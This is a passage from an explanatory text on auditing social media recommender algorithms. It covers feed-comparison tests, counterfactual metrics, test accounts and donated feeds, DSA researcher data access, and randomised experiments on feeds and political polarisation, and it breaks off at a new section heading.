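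Conversely, when feeds are short, the test can miss differences that matter. In the Twitter data, the average share of hostile tweets rose from 8.5% to 11.6%. For a share *p*, the Fisher information is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), so the larger of the two distances is 0.031² ÷ (0.085 × 0.915), or about 0.012. A user whose feeds differed by this average amount would pass with 50 posts from each feed, and even with 500. The test would need about 620 posts from each feed to detect this difference, which is unmistakable across 806 people. A platform could therefore pass for nearly every user while adding substantial hostility across a country.

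Testing more users also raises the risk of a false failure, because a platform fails the audit if it fails the test for any one user. Cen and colleagues therefore cap α at 1/*n* for *n* users. With 20 users, that permits an α of 5%, but 20 independent tests at that level would have a 64% chance of wrongly failing a platform that matched the baseline. An auditor who wanted to keep the overall risk to 5% could set α at 0.25%, which would raise the permitted difference between two 50-post feeds from 0.39 to 0.60.

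### What a pass guarantees

Cen and colleagues prove that if both feeds come from the same model, the chance of a wrongful failure for one user is at most α as the feeds become very long. The proof uses the Fisher information at the midpoint of the true parameters. The auditor doesn't know those parameters, so the practical test uses the two estimates instead, which makes the guarantee approximate. With a single parameter, the long-run test is also the most powerful unbiased test. An unbiased test is at least as likely to report a difference when there is one as when there isn't.

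Comparing a feed with a reference feed protects the platform against false accusations more than it protects the public. A feed passes if the auditor cannot tell it apart from the reference feed, which happens easily when the feeds are short or the model is crude. For example, a model that uses only the average hostility score cannot distinguish a feed of 50 posts that each score 1 from a feed with ten posts that score 5 and 40 that score 0, because both average 1.

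The test is meant to capture influence on people's decisions without observing those decisions. The argument comes from Cen and Shah's *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2021). They imagine a reader who forms beliefs from a feed and then uses them to decide, for instance, whether to get vaccinated. The feed most affects a reader who has no prior opinions and draws the most precise conclusions the posts allow, whom they call the "most gullible user". If this reader would make indistinguishable decisions after either feed, so would everyone else. The conclusion depends on a simplified account of how people reason and covers only influence that passes through the chosen parameters.

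The proofs also assume that the posts in a feed are independent. Real feeds break this assumption when several accounts share the same story. Suppose each feed has 50 posts, consisting of ten stories repeated five times each. The averages then vary as much as they would with ten posts, but the test still uses the threshold for 50. It would wrongly fail a platform identical to the baseline about 38% of the time instead of 5%.

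Cen and colleagues admit that a harmful feed can pass if its baseline is just as harmful, as with the rumours about the mosque. The squared distance adds to the problem for an audit of tolerance because it doesn't distinguish a more hostile feed from a less hostile one. If 40% of the posts in a resident's 50-post baseline attacked the mosque and the platform cut that to 5%, the distance weighted by the baseline's information would be 0.51. That is more than three times the threshold, so the platform would fail for reducing hostility. An auditor could avoid this by failing only feeds that are more hostile than the baseline, but that requires a judgement about which content is bad, which the test was designed to avoid.

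The 2021 version of the test also has a loophole, because it weights the distance by only one feed's Fisher information. If that feed is the audited one, a platform can pass more easily by making its content more varied. With 50 posts, a difference of 0.6 between averages fails when the variance is 1 (a weighted distance of 0.36, against a threshold of 0.154) but passes when the variance is 4 (0.09). Cen and Shah present this as a benefit, because it encourages platforms to show a range of views. In an audit of hostility, though, more variety can mean adding some very hostile posts and some very kind ones. The later version largely closes the loophole by using both feeds' Fisher information, but in simulations with 30-post feeds, slightly more variety could still raise the pass rate.

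### Changing the user and keeping the algorithm

An auditor can also work without a reference feed by comparing how an algorithm responds to two different inputs. Cen and Shah designed their original test for rules that require the algorithm to behave similarly for both. One of their examples is a rule that left-leaning and right-leaning users should get similar medical articles about COVID-19. Another would forbid advertisers from targeting people by sexual orientation, so an auditor would compare two invented users who differ only in sexual orientation. For the town with the mosque, the auditor could create two accounts that differ only in whether they follow the mosque's page, and check whether one gets more hostile posts.

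Akpinar and colleagues turned this idea into a general procedure for what they call counterfactual metrics, which measure how recommendations would change if the data were different. The auditor decides which changes to allow in the user's history or in other people's data, gets the algorithm's recommendation after each change, and calculates a metric from the results. Two of these metrics are reachability, which earlier researchers had proposed, and stability, which Akpinar and colleagues introduced.

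Reachability measures whether users can get a particular item by changing their own behaviour. For item *k*, it is

max over *w* in *W* of P(*Y*ʷ = *k*)

where *W* contains every version of the user's ratings that differs from the real one in at most *B* places, and *Y*ʷ is the next recommendation after change *w*. Suppose a resident who has watched several videos against the mosque becomes curious about the other side. If no change to five of her ratings raises the chance of an interview with a worshipper above 1%, the interview is practically out of reach, however much she wants to see it. If instead some set of five changes raises the chance to 60%, she has real influence over her feed, at least in principle.

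Stability measures how much one user's recommendations depend on other people's behaviour:

max over *w* in *W* of *d*(*Y*, *Y*ʷ)

Here *W* is the set of training datasets that differ from the real one in the data of at most *B* other users, *Y* is the recommendation with the real data, and *d* measures the distance between two recommendations. A low value means high stability. The auditor has to choose *d*. Akpinar and colleagues note that swapping a video of one dog breed for a video of another might not count as a large change, whereas swapping a dog video for a political one might. The metric is relevant to tolerance because a small, coordinated group could try to push anti-mosque posts into other people's feeds by engaging heavily with those posts. If changing the data of 50 accounts can replace a football video in a neighbour's feed with one of those posts, the system is open to such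 a campaign.

Both formulas measure the largest possible effect, which can be hard to find and unrealistic. With 1,000 items, there are more than eight trillion ways to choose the five ratings to change, and few people would happen to choose the five with the largest effect. Earlier researchers found efficient methods for some simple recommenders. For more complex systems, Akpinar and colleagues suggest averaging the effect over random changes instead. Their metrics also cover only one user and one recommendation at a time, so they miss effects that build up as a changed feed alters what the user does next.

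A system can score well on these metrics and still spread contempt. If it showed every resident the same hostile posts, whatever they or their neighbours did, it would be perfectly stable and would treat followers of the mosque's page like everyone else. Counterfactual metrics can show that the algorithm responds to the wrong things, but the auditor has to measure hostility separately.

They also require more access than the term "black box" suggests. An outsider can roughly test reachability by creating accounts and varying their behaviour. Measuring stability requires retraining the recommender on altered data from other users, which in practice only the company can do.

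## Collecting the feeds that an audit needs

Nobody outside a company can look up what its platform showed people last month. An auditor who wants to compare feeds has to generate them with test accounts, ask users to donate theirs, use the law to obtain data, or work inside the company. These methods produce different data, so the auditor needs a precise question before choosing one.

### From a risk to a test

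In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) propose a procedure for turning a broad risk into something testable. They designed it for the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), but it works for other criteria. The auditor first studies the platform and assembles a team that includes representatives of the people at risk. The team then writes risk scenarios, selects the most urgent, chooses and carries out measurements, and publishes a report detailed enough for others to repeat the audit.

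A scenario identifies the affected party, their relevant characteristics, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider effect on society. In Meßmer and Degeling's example, a young adult in a personal crisis sees far too many self-harm videos in TikTok's For You feed, which may worsen a general mental health crisis among young adults. To test this, an auditor could create accounts with stated ages between 18 and 25. The accounts would scroll for 60 minutes a day, pause on videos about depression and search for related topics. The auditor would decide beforehand how many self-harm videos count as excessive, then record and label the recommended videos.

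In the town with the mosque, the worshippers are the affected party, but their neighbours' feeds matter most, so the test accounts should imitate the neighbours. One might follow the local newspaper and football club and watch every video about the town to the end. A second might do the same but also watch one video attacking the mosque on the first day. If the auditor records both feeds for two weeks, the difference between them shows how strongly the recommender responds to that video.

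Meßmer and Degeling rank possible measurements by how much of the scenario each would reveal and how difficult it would be. They suggest combining methods, for instance by adding a survey of 1,000 users, because test accounts can show how quickly a recommender adapts but reveal little about whether anyone suffers.

### Test accounts and advertising to minors

The DSA prohibits platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) used pairs of test accounts to check whether TikTok complies. One account in each pair had a stated age of 16 or 17, and the other 20 or 21. The two accounts had the same gender and interest, and both used a German internet connection.

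The researchers spent a day establishing each account's interest on TikTok. The software searched for terms such as "makeup" and used a language model to judge from each video's description whether it matched the interest. The account watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them. This phase ended after 25 matching videos or 51 candidate videos. In December 2025, each account spent an hour a day for ten days in the For You feed, reacting to matching videos in the same way and skipping the rest. Both accounts in a pair ran at the same time.

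The software recorded 7,095 videos, and a second model found advertising in 1,346 of them. Formal ads are those that a company pays TikTok to show, and the DSA's ban covers only these. In creator ads, influencers or brands promote products without paying TikTok. Most of the creator ads lacked the label TikTok requires. For each account, the table shows how many of its creator ads matched its interest, and how many of the creator ads shown to other accounts in the same age group were on that topic.

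| Account | Matching creator ads | Same topic in other accounts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 136 of 148 (92%) | 5 of 89 (6%) | 86 |
| Fitness, minor | 40 of 45 (89%) | 10 of 192 (5%) | 84 |
| Gaming, minor | 41 of 44 (93%) | 0 of 193 (0%) | 93 |
| Beauty, adult | 154 of 240 (64%) | 12 of 326 (4%) | 60 |
| Fitness, adult | 214 of 233 (92%) | 82 of 333 (25%) | 67 |
| Gaming, adult | 82 of 93 (88%) | 4 of 473 (1%) | 87 |

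Solarova and colleagues call this difference the profiling effect. They report that it was five to eight times larger for minors' creator ads than for adults' formal ads, where it ranged from 10 to 16 points. But that comparison changes the kind of advertising as well as the age group. For creator ads alone, the minors' figures are 1.1 to 1.4 times the adults'. The measure also doesn't separate targeted advertising from ordinary personalisation. An account that likes every gaming video will get more gaming videos, including some in which a player promotes a keyboard. The audit does show that a 16-year-old can get a feed full of unlabelled advertising matched to her interests without any breach of the DSA's ban.

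Formal ads made up 1.2% of the minors' videos and 11% of the adults', and the researchers conclude that TikTok complies with the ban. But the evidence on profiling is thin because the minors saw only 28 formal ads. Three of the gaming account's seven formal ads matched its interest, compared with two of 21 for the other minors. The researchers mark this difference as statistically significant in a table, but write in the text that the numbers are too small for a reliable conclusion. The caution is justified, because Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples better, gives a p-value of 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05.

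The researchers excluded a fourth pair of accounts, whose interest was politics. Both accounts' feeds had drifted into AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics, which the labelling model sometimes mislabelled and people found hard to label too. An audit of tolerance would have to handle a lot of material like this.

Test accounts need no cooperation from the platform, and the auditor controls everything they do. But they are expensive to run, because software has to analyse videos as they appear and staff have to watch for failures and bans. Their typical bias is that they are simpler than real users. These accounts were new and had one interest each, unlike most teenagers' accounts. Using more accounts doesn't fix this. Meßmer and Degeling describe a YouTube study that trained 100,000 test accounts, and note that even these might not represent actual users.

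### How many accounts are enough

Suppose an auditor wants to be able to detect a difference as large as the one between Twitter's chronological and engagement-based feeds (8.5% and 11.6% hostile tweets). The auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If all posts were independent, the number needed from each type of feed would be

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² = 7.84 × 0.180 ÷ 0.00096 ≈ 1,470

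where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard normal values for the chosen risks. With 50 posts per account, this means 30 accounts for each type of feed.

But posts in one person's feed tend to be alike, so each extra post adds less information. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if posts from the same feed are no more alike than posts from different feeds, and 1 if every feed is either entirely hostile or entirely free of hostility. The auditor has to multiply *n* by the design effect:

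design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of posts per account. Assume that ρ is 0.05. With 50 posts per account, the design effect is 3.45, and the auditor needs about 5,070 posts from 102 accounts for each type of feed. Collecting 500 posts per account reduces the number of accounts only to 77. However long the accounts scroll, the auditor still needs at least 74, so it's usually better to add accounts than to run a few of them for longer. The assumed value matters a great deal. If ρ were 0.2, the auditor would need 318 accounts with 50 posts each, so a pilot study to estimate it is worth the cost.

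These figures apply when different accounts supply the two types of feed. Donors who supply both, as the Twitter volunteers did, can each be compared with themselves. If each donor's habits raised or lowered hostility equally in both feeds, 28 donors with 50 posts per feed would be enough. The number needed rises toward 102 as the algorithm's effect varies more from person to person.

The TikTok audit had only one account for each combination of age and interest, and its significance tests treated every ad as independent. The adult fitness account received 301 formal ads, of which 19% matched its interest, compared with 9% for the other adults. If ρ were 0.05 there too, those 301 ads would carry about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The result for creator ads is much less likely to be due to chance, because all six accounts show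 a difference of at least 60 points.

### Feeds donated by real users

An auditor who collects donated feeds does not have to invent users. The auditor recruits volunteers, obtains their consent and asks them to install a browser extension that copies posts as they load, as Milli and colleagues did on Twitter. Recruitment, payment and the protection of personal data make up most of the cost.

The feeds reflect years of real behaviour, but the auditor can rarely reconstruct that behaviour and so may not know why a post appeared. A browser extension also misses whatever people see in a phone app. The most common bias comes from who volunteers. Meßmer and Degeling cite DataSkop, a German project that collected YouTube recommendations during the 2021 federal election. It recruited through public channels, and some kinds of user were much easier to reach than others.

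In an audit of tolerance, the people who don't volunteer may be the ones whose feeds matter most. If 2% of a town's residents see long runs of posts against the mosque, a random sample of 300 would include about six of them. If those residents are half as likely as others to help a university study hate speech, the sample would include about three. Weighting the sample by age and sex would not correct this.

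Users in the EU can also request their data from a platform under data protection law and pass it on to auditors. Stravato Emes (2026) reports in *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* that the data TikTok provides contains lists of links with times, but not the videos. Once a link expires, nobody can tell what the user saw.

### What platforms must give researchers

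Platforms once gave researchers much of their data voluntarily through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software request data directly. Twitter ended free API access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle research tool in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The DSA replaces some of this voluntary access with legal rights. Since 2023, Article 40(12) has given eligible researchers access to data that is already public on the largest platforms. Article 40(4), in full effect since October 2025, covers non-public data and requires approval from a national regulator (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*).

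An application for non-public data must concern a systemic risk in the EU, meaning one of the broad harms to society listed in the DSA, and the data must not be available in other ways. *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson, describes the procedure. A regulator first checks the application, and then the regulator in the platform's home country assesses it fully. This is usually the Irish regulator, because most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland. If it approves the application, it orders the company to provide the data. The company can ask for changes or go to court, and mediation may follow before the researcher receives any data.

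Regulators had not approved any applications by mid-September 2026, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Applicants need a data management plan, a data protection assessment and certified levels of security, and they have to apply separately for each platform. This takes a research group months of work, with no guarantee of a result. But approval could give them data that no outsider can collect, such as a platform's internal labels for problematic posts. Researchers have also asked for the results of companies' own experiments.

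Public data has been hard to get too. The European Commission found that X accepted only 4.7% of requests, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give one organisation, Democracy Reporting International, free access until the end of June for research on the Hungarian elections. In July, the Commission accepted X's promise to offer eligible researchers a free API, vet them faster and stop prohibiting them from scraping (copying public pages automatically). Researchers will have to submit new applications to find out whether X keeps that promise, according to *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026).

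An auditor can use public data to find out which posts were available and to build a reference feed, but even full access would not show which posts a particular user saw, so the auditor could not reconstruct a personalised feed. Public data is also incomplete. Stravato Emes cites research in which the APIs omitted about half of the content on Instagram's Explore page and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's For You feed. Between 18% and 23% of posts became inaccessible within weeks. If platforms delete hostile posts more often than others, an auditor who collects data a month late will find less hostility than users saw.

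### Logs and experiments inside the company

A company can take a random sample of its real users and look up every post they saw. It can also change the ranking for some of them and compare the results. When Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, it kept a control group on the old feed. According to Meßmer and Degeling, the company's researchers later compared the groups and found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left, but they could not explain why.

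Such experiments cost the company little and avoid the biases of invented users and volunteers. But the company decides what to record, which experiments to run and what to publish. A regulator can demand the records. A paid auditor also works inside the company, but might not use that access to test what the algorithm does.

In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined how paid auditors worked in the first round of DSA audits. They compared the public versions of four reports from 2024, which covered YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The comparison covered whether users could control their recommendations, whether the platform kept profiled advertising away from minors, and whether advertisers avoided targeting people by sensitive data, such as health or political opinions.

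The auditors used techniques from financial auditing, such as reading documents, interviewing staff and checking that a control worked at a given moment. To assess user control, YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing a setting and concluded that the setting influenced them, but did not report by how much. Meta's auditors confirmed that the setting existed and was easy to reach. TikTok's auditors wrote that they could not establish whether the setting had worked throughout the audit period, because they lacked evidence about all the changes to the system.

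On minors, YouTube's auditors said they had validated the system that distinguishes minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figures. Meta's auditors accepted the age that users had entered. Both sets of auditors reached positive conclusions, while TikTok received negative ones where its auditors admitted that they could not check something. Solarova and colleagues suggest that the audits may reward confidence more than evidence. The concern is reasonable, but the comparison covers only four reports by two firms, and the confidential versions may contain tests that the public ones omit.

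They propose adding behavioural audits, in which simulated users test what an algorithm does. Three of the four researchers also worked on the TikTok audit, which puts the proposal into practice. Its results were consistent with TikTok complying with the advertising ban. Its main discovery was a kind of advertising that the ban does not cover, which an auditor who only checked the company's controls against the law would have had no reason to look for.

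### If the platform recognises the audit

A platform could probably have identified the TikTok test accounts. They were new, used a desktop browser for an hour a day, and liked and bookmarked every video on one subject while skipping everything else. Automated browsers can also leave technical traces, which companies already look for to catch spammers. Meßmer and Degeling warn that a recommender might detect test accounts and treat them differently, though they don't present this as something a platform is known to have done. Volkswagen did the equivalent with diesel cars, whose software recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

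A test can also go wrong without any deception. A spam filter would change the feeds of accounts it finds suspicious and restricts, even if nobody at the company knew about the audit. Companies can also respond to the indicator rather than the problem it is meant to measure. Meßmer and Degeling give the example of a platform that bans certain hashtags for self-harm. Users switch to new ones, and an auditor who counts the old hashtags records an improvement although the videos are still there.

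Auditors can make it harder for a platform to detect their accounts by varying the accounts' hours and devices, and by keeping the audit's dates and indicators secret until they have collected the data. They can deposit the plan with a third party beforehand, so that they can't change the indicators later to suit the results. To test whether detection changes the feed, they can run two groups of accounts with the same interests and history, one of them obviously automated. If the obvious group gets a less hostile feed, automation affects what the platform shows, but matching feeds don't rule out an effect, because the platform may have recognised both groups.

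Donated feeds provide a better check, because a company would have to know who the volunteers were to treat them differently. If 4% of posts are hostile in the test accounts' feeds but 9% are in the feeds of donors with similar interests, the company may have detected the test accounts, or it may have more data on people who have used the platform for years. A regulator could investigate by demanding the logs of a random sample of ordinary users for the same dates. The company would supply those logs, but donors' recordings can help verify them. If a donor's log omits posts that the browser extension recorded, the regulator has reason to distrust the other logs.

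## Measuring what a feed does to people

Even with complete logs, an auditor would learn only what people saw. Suppose the logs show that a mosque's neighbours saw an average of 60 posts against it last month. Some neighbours may have come to dislike the worshippers more, most may have scrolled past, and a few may have felt disgusted enough by the posts to defend the mosque. Comparing people who saw many of these posts with people who saw few would not isolate the posts' effect, because a recommender sends such posts to people who already react to them.

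### How a feed experiment works

A randomised experiment avoids this problem. Researchers recruit users, change the feeds of a randomly chosen group, and leave the other feeds alone as a control. With enough people, the two groups are alike on average in age, politics and everything else. If their survey answers later differ, the cause is either the changed feed or chance. The estimated effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of it.

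Feeds tend to have small effects on attitudes, so these experiments need many people. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × 7.84 ÷ *d*²

people. An auditor with 250 volunteers in each group can detect an effect of 0.25 standard deviations. An effect of 0.027, which is what the longest recent experiment found, would take about 21,500 people in each group. Asking the same question before the experiment helps, because it multiplies *n* by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between a person's first and second answers. If *r* is 0.8, about 7,700 people per group are enough. When an experiment with a few hundred volunteers finds nothing, the auditor has learned very little.

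### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

For several years the main evidence came from a partnership between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some users to chronological feeds from 24 September to 23 December 2020 (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

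*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the results. People with chronological feeds used the platforms less. On Facebook, their feeds contained over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources but about half as much uncivil content. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in polarisation on issues, knowledge of the election, turnout or affective polarisation, which is the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other one.

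Three other experiments in the project also detected no effect on polarisation. One removed reshared posts, which cut the share of untrustworthy news sources from 6.2% to 2.5%. Another reduced content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The last, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political advertisements for six weeks.

### The dispute over the control group

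Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with Facebook's algorithm as it ran during those three months. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Facebook changed the algorithm during that period. It made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the election, some of them to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes in their paper.

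Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to track views of more than a thousand news sources. The share of views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day. Guess and colleagues had reported that content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole drop and had the same effect throughout the experiment, the difference would have been about 22% with Facebook's usual algorithm. This probably overcorrects, because nearly six weeks of the experiment came before the election. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently. The algorithmic feed may well have shown less content from these sources even without the emergency changes, but how much less is unknown.

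*Science*, which had published the original study, printed the criticism with an editorial and a reply from the study's authors, Courthouse News reported. The researchers had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. This is a fair answer to any suggestion that Facebook hid the changes, but the comparison is still missing because the timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are not public. Bagchi and colleagues did not examine attitudes, so their work does not show whether the finding on polarisation would have changed too.

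An auditor can detect changes to a platform's ranking during an experiment by recording the control group's feeds throughout.

### Moving hostile posts on X

A switch to a chronological feed changes many things at once. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed only how many posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or partisan animosity people saw on X. A language model checked political posts for the eight variables that Jia and colleagues had used, and classified a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. A browser extension then moved the hostile posts within the feed.

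The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) describes two ten-day experiments run in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans. Feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days. One experiment, with 727 people, then pushed hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds. The other, with 529, added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group.

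Pushing the posts down cut exposure to them by 91%. On the 100-degree feeling thermometer, the treatment group was then 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party's supporters than the control group (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). Adding posts raised exposure by 23% and made people 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, but chance is an unlikely explanation for both effects because they had opposite signs, as predicted, and questions inside the feed gave similar results. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

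In the earlier mock-feed experiment, which showed people only politics, pushing such posts down shifted feelings by more than five degrees. In real feeds, where about a third of posts were political, the shift was less than half as large. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so it cannot show how long the effect lasts.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the two feeds that X offers, whereas Piccardi and colleagues tested a ranking that it does not. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 1,206 of these users had used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching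 the algorithm on and of switching it off.

Switching the algorithm on made people's views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on these views. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarisation or party loyalty.

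The accounts people follow may explain the asymmetry. After switching the algorithm on, 11.7% of users followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% in the control group. Those who switched it off kept the accounts they already followed. The chronological feed of someone who has used the algorithm for years therefore still reflects some of the algorithm's influence, which makes that feed a weaker baseline. After seven weeks of algorithmic ranking, users' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the control group's did, although that comparison used data from only 599 people.

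People's feeds before the experiment were not randomly assigned, and those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that unmeasured differences, such as a desire for control, could explain part of it.

### Five rankings over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report the longest of these experiments. They held a competition for alternative ranking algorithms, chose three entries, and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied one of the five to the desktop feeds of participants on Facebook, Reddit and X, or left the feeds alone. The sample was 9,386 Americans. The five algorithms were:

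- **Uprank Bridging**, which moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic**, which also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage
- **Challenging Stereotypes**, which replaced political posts with ones in which, for instance, liberals take a typically conservative position
- **Diverse Approval**, which replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value
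- **Add News**, which inserted news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics

Taken together, the five reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations (*p* < 0.05). The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. If the index follows a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person with a changed feed would be less polarised than one from the control group about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the changes had no effect.

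The results call for some caution. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, so the risk of at least one false positive was about 40% if the tests were independent. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, although dropouts did not differ noticeably between groups. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own summary, also reports that the questions inside the feed showed no effects. However, the estimated effects of all five algorithms were in the direction of less polarisation, and two were statistically significant on their own: Add News (0.044) and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic (0.042). The researchers found no significant effect on empathy or support for partisan violence, and even Add News did not significantly improve knowledge of the news.

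The effect on business was small and mixed. Participants spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. A company can't assume that a less divisive feed will reduce the time users spend on it.

### Why the findings differ

| Experiment | Platform | Change to the feed | Participants | Length of change | Feelings between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | Chronological order | About 44,000 | 3 months | No effect detected |
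| Piccardi and colleagues | X | Hostile posts moved down | 727 | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | Algorithm switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | No effect detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | Algorithm switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | No effect detected |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit, X | Five new rankings | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller |

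The type of change to the feed explains the pattern better than the length of the experiment, since the shortest experiment found the largest shift. The experiments that selected posts for their content reduced polarisation, while those that only switched between existing feeds did not. On Facebook, the chronological feed showed fewer uncivil posts but more untrustworthy ones, and the two effects may have cancelled out.

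Findings also depend on which outcome a study measures. Gauthier and colleagues would have reported that X's algorithm had no political effect if they had asked only about parties. They suggest that feelings about parties are too rigid to move much in a few weeks, while opinions on a current event shift more easily. The two experiments that found less polarisation also measured different things. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party. The 1.5 degrees in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge also includes cooling towards people's own party, so the two figures are less alike than they look.

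Platforms differ in how much politics they show. In the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X, about half of the posts were political. On Facebook in 2020, posts with links to political news made up 3.9% of what American adults saw. That category is narrower than political posts as a whole, but the difference is large enough to suggest that reordering a Facebook feed changes much less of a person's political reading than reordering an X feed does.

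The control groups also had different histories. Facebook users in 2020 had already used an algorithmically ranked feed for years, like the X users for whom switching the algorithm off had no effect. Nobody tested switching the algorithm on for Facebook users who had never had it.

Finally, some of the results may not conflict, because an effect of 0.027 standard deviations could easily have gone unnoticed. An experiment that splits 23,000 people into two equal groups can reliably detect effects down to about 0.037 standard deviations without baseline answers. Baseline answers lower that threshold, while weighting the sample to represent all users raises it.

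### What randomising individuals misses

All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people on platforms with many millions of users. They measured the first of the two quantities below, but an auditor usually wants the second:

effect in the experiment = *Y*(new feed, others on old) − *Y*(old feed, others on old)

effect of a launch = *Y*(new feed, others on new) − *Y*(old feed, others on old)

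Here *Y* is a person's average answer, given their own feed and everybody else's. The two effects are equal only if other people's feeds make no difference to that person.

On a social network, one person's feed can affect what other people see. Iyer notes that participants with chronological feeds in 2020 still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic. If those friends reshared something the algorithm had shown them, it reached the chronological group too. Participants can also affect the control group, because those who become less hostile may share fewer hostile posts with it. Both kinds of spillover make the groups more alike, so the experiment understates the effect.

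Authors respond to a ranking only once it affects a large part of their audience. The Polish party that made its posts more negative after Facebook's 2018 change did so because its whole audience had moved to the new formula. Suppose a new ranking makes readers one degree colder towards a minority, and that authors, once they learn what it rewards, post material that makes everyone another three degrees colder. A test on 1% of users would measure a one-degree effect, and a test on half of all users would measure the same effect even after authors had adapted, because their new posts would make both groups three degrees colder.

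Effects on institutions are even harder to measure. Posts from news organisations made up about 27% of the chronological feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X and 11% of the algorithmic ones. Readers might show little change after seven weeks, but if a local newspaper lost enough traffic to close, the whole town would lose its reporting, whichever feed people used. A survey of users also misses effects on people without accounts, such as a worshipper whose neighbour, influenced by a feed, has stopped greeting her.

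Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide launch would reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, because people who write posts would adapt and because the extension could not change feeds on phones. This is plausible but untested, and those people could also learn to imitate the signs of compassion that raise a post's ranking. Some members of the team are now building similar feeds for the social network Bluesky, which may show how people change what they post.

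An auditor with a company's cooperation could randomise whole towns and survey residents, including non-users. Because residents of the same town tend to resemble each other, this would take about five times as many people as randomising individuals (a design effect of 4.98), assuming 200 interviews per town and an intraclass correlation of 0.02. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would then take about 40 towns in each group, and detecting one of 0.027 would take more than 530. Posts also cross town boundaries, so some spillover would remain.

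### Asking people how they are

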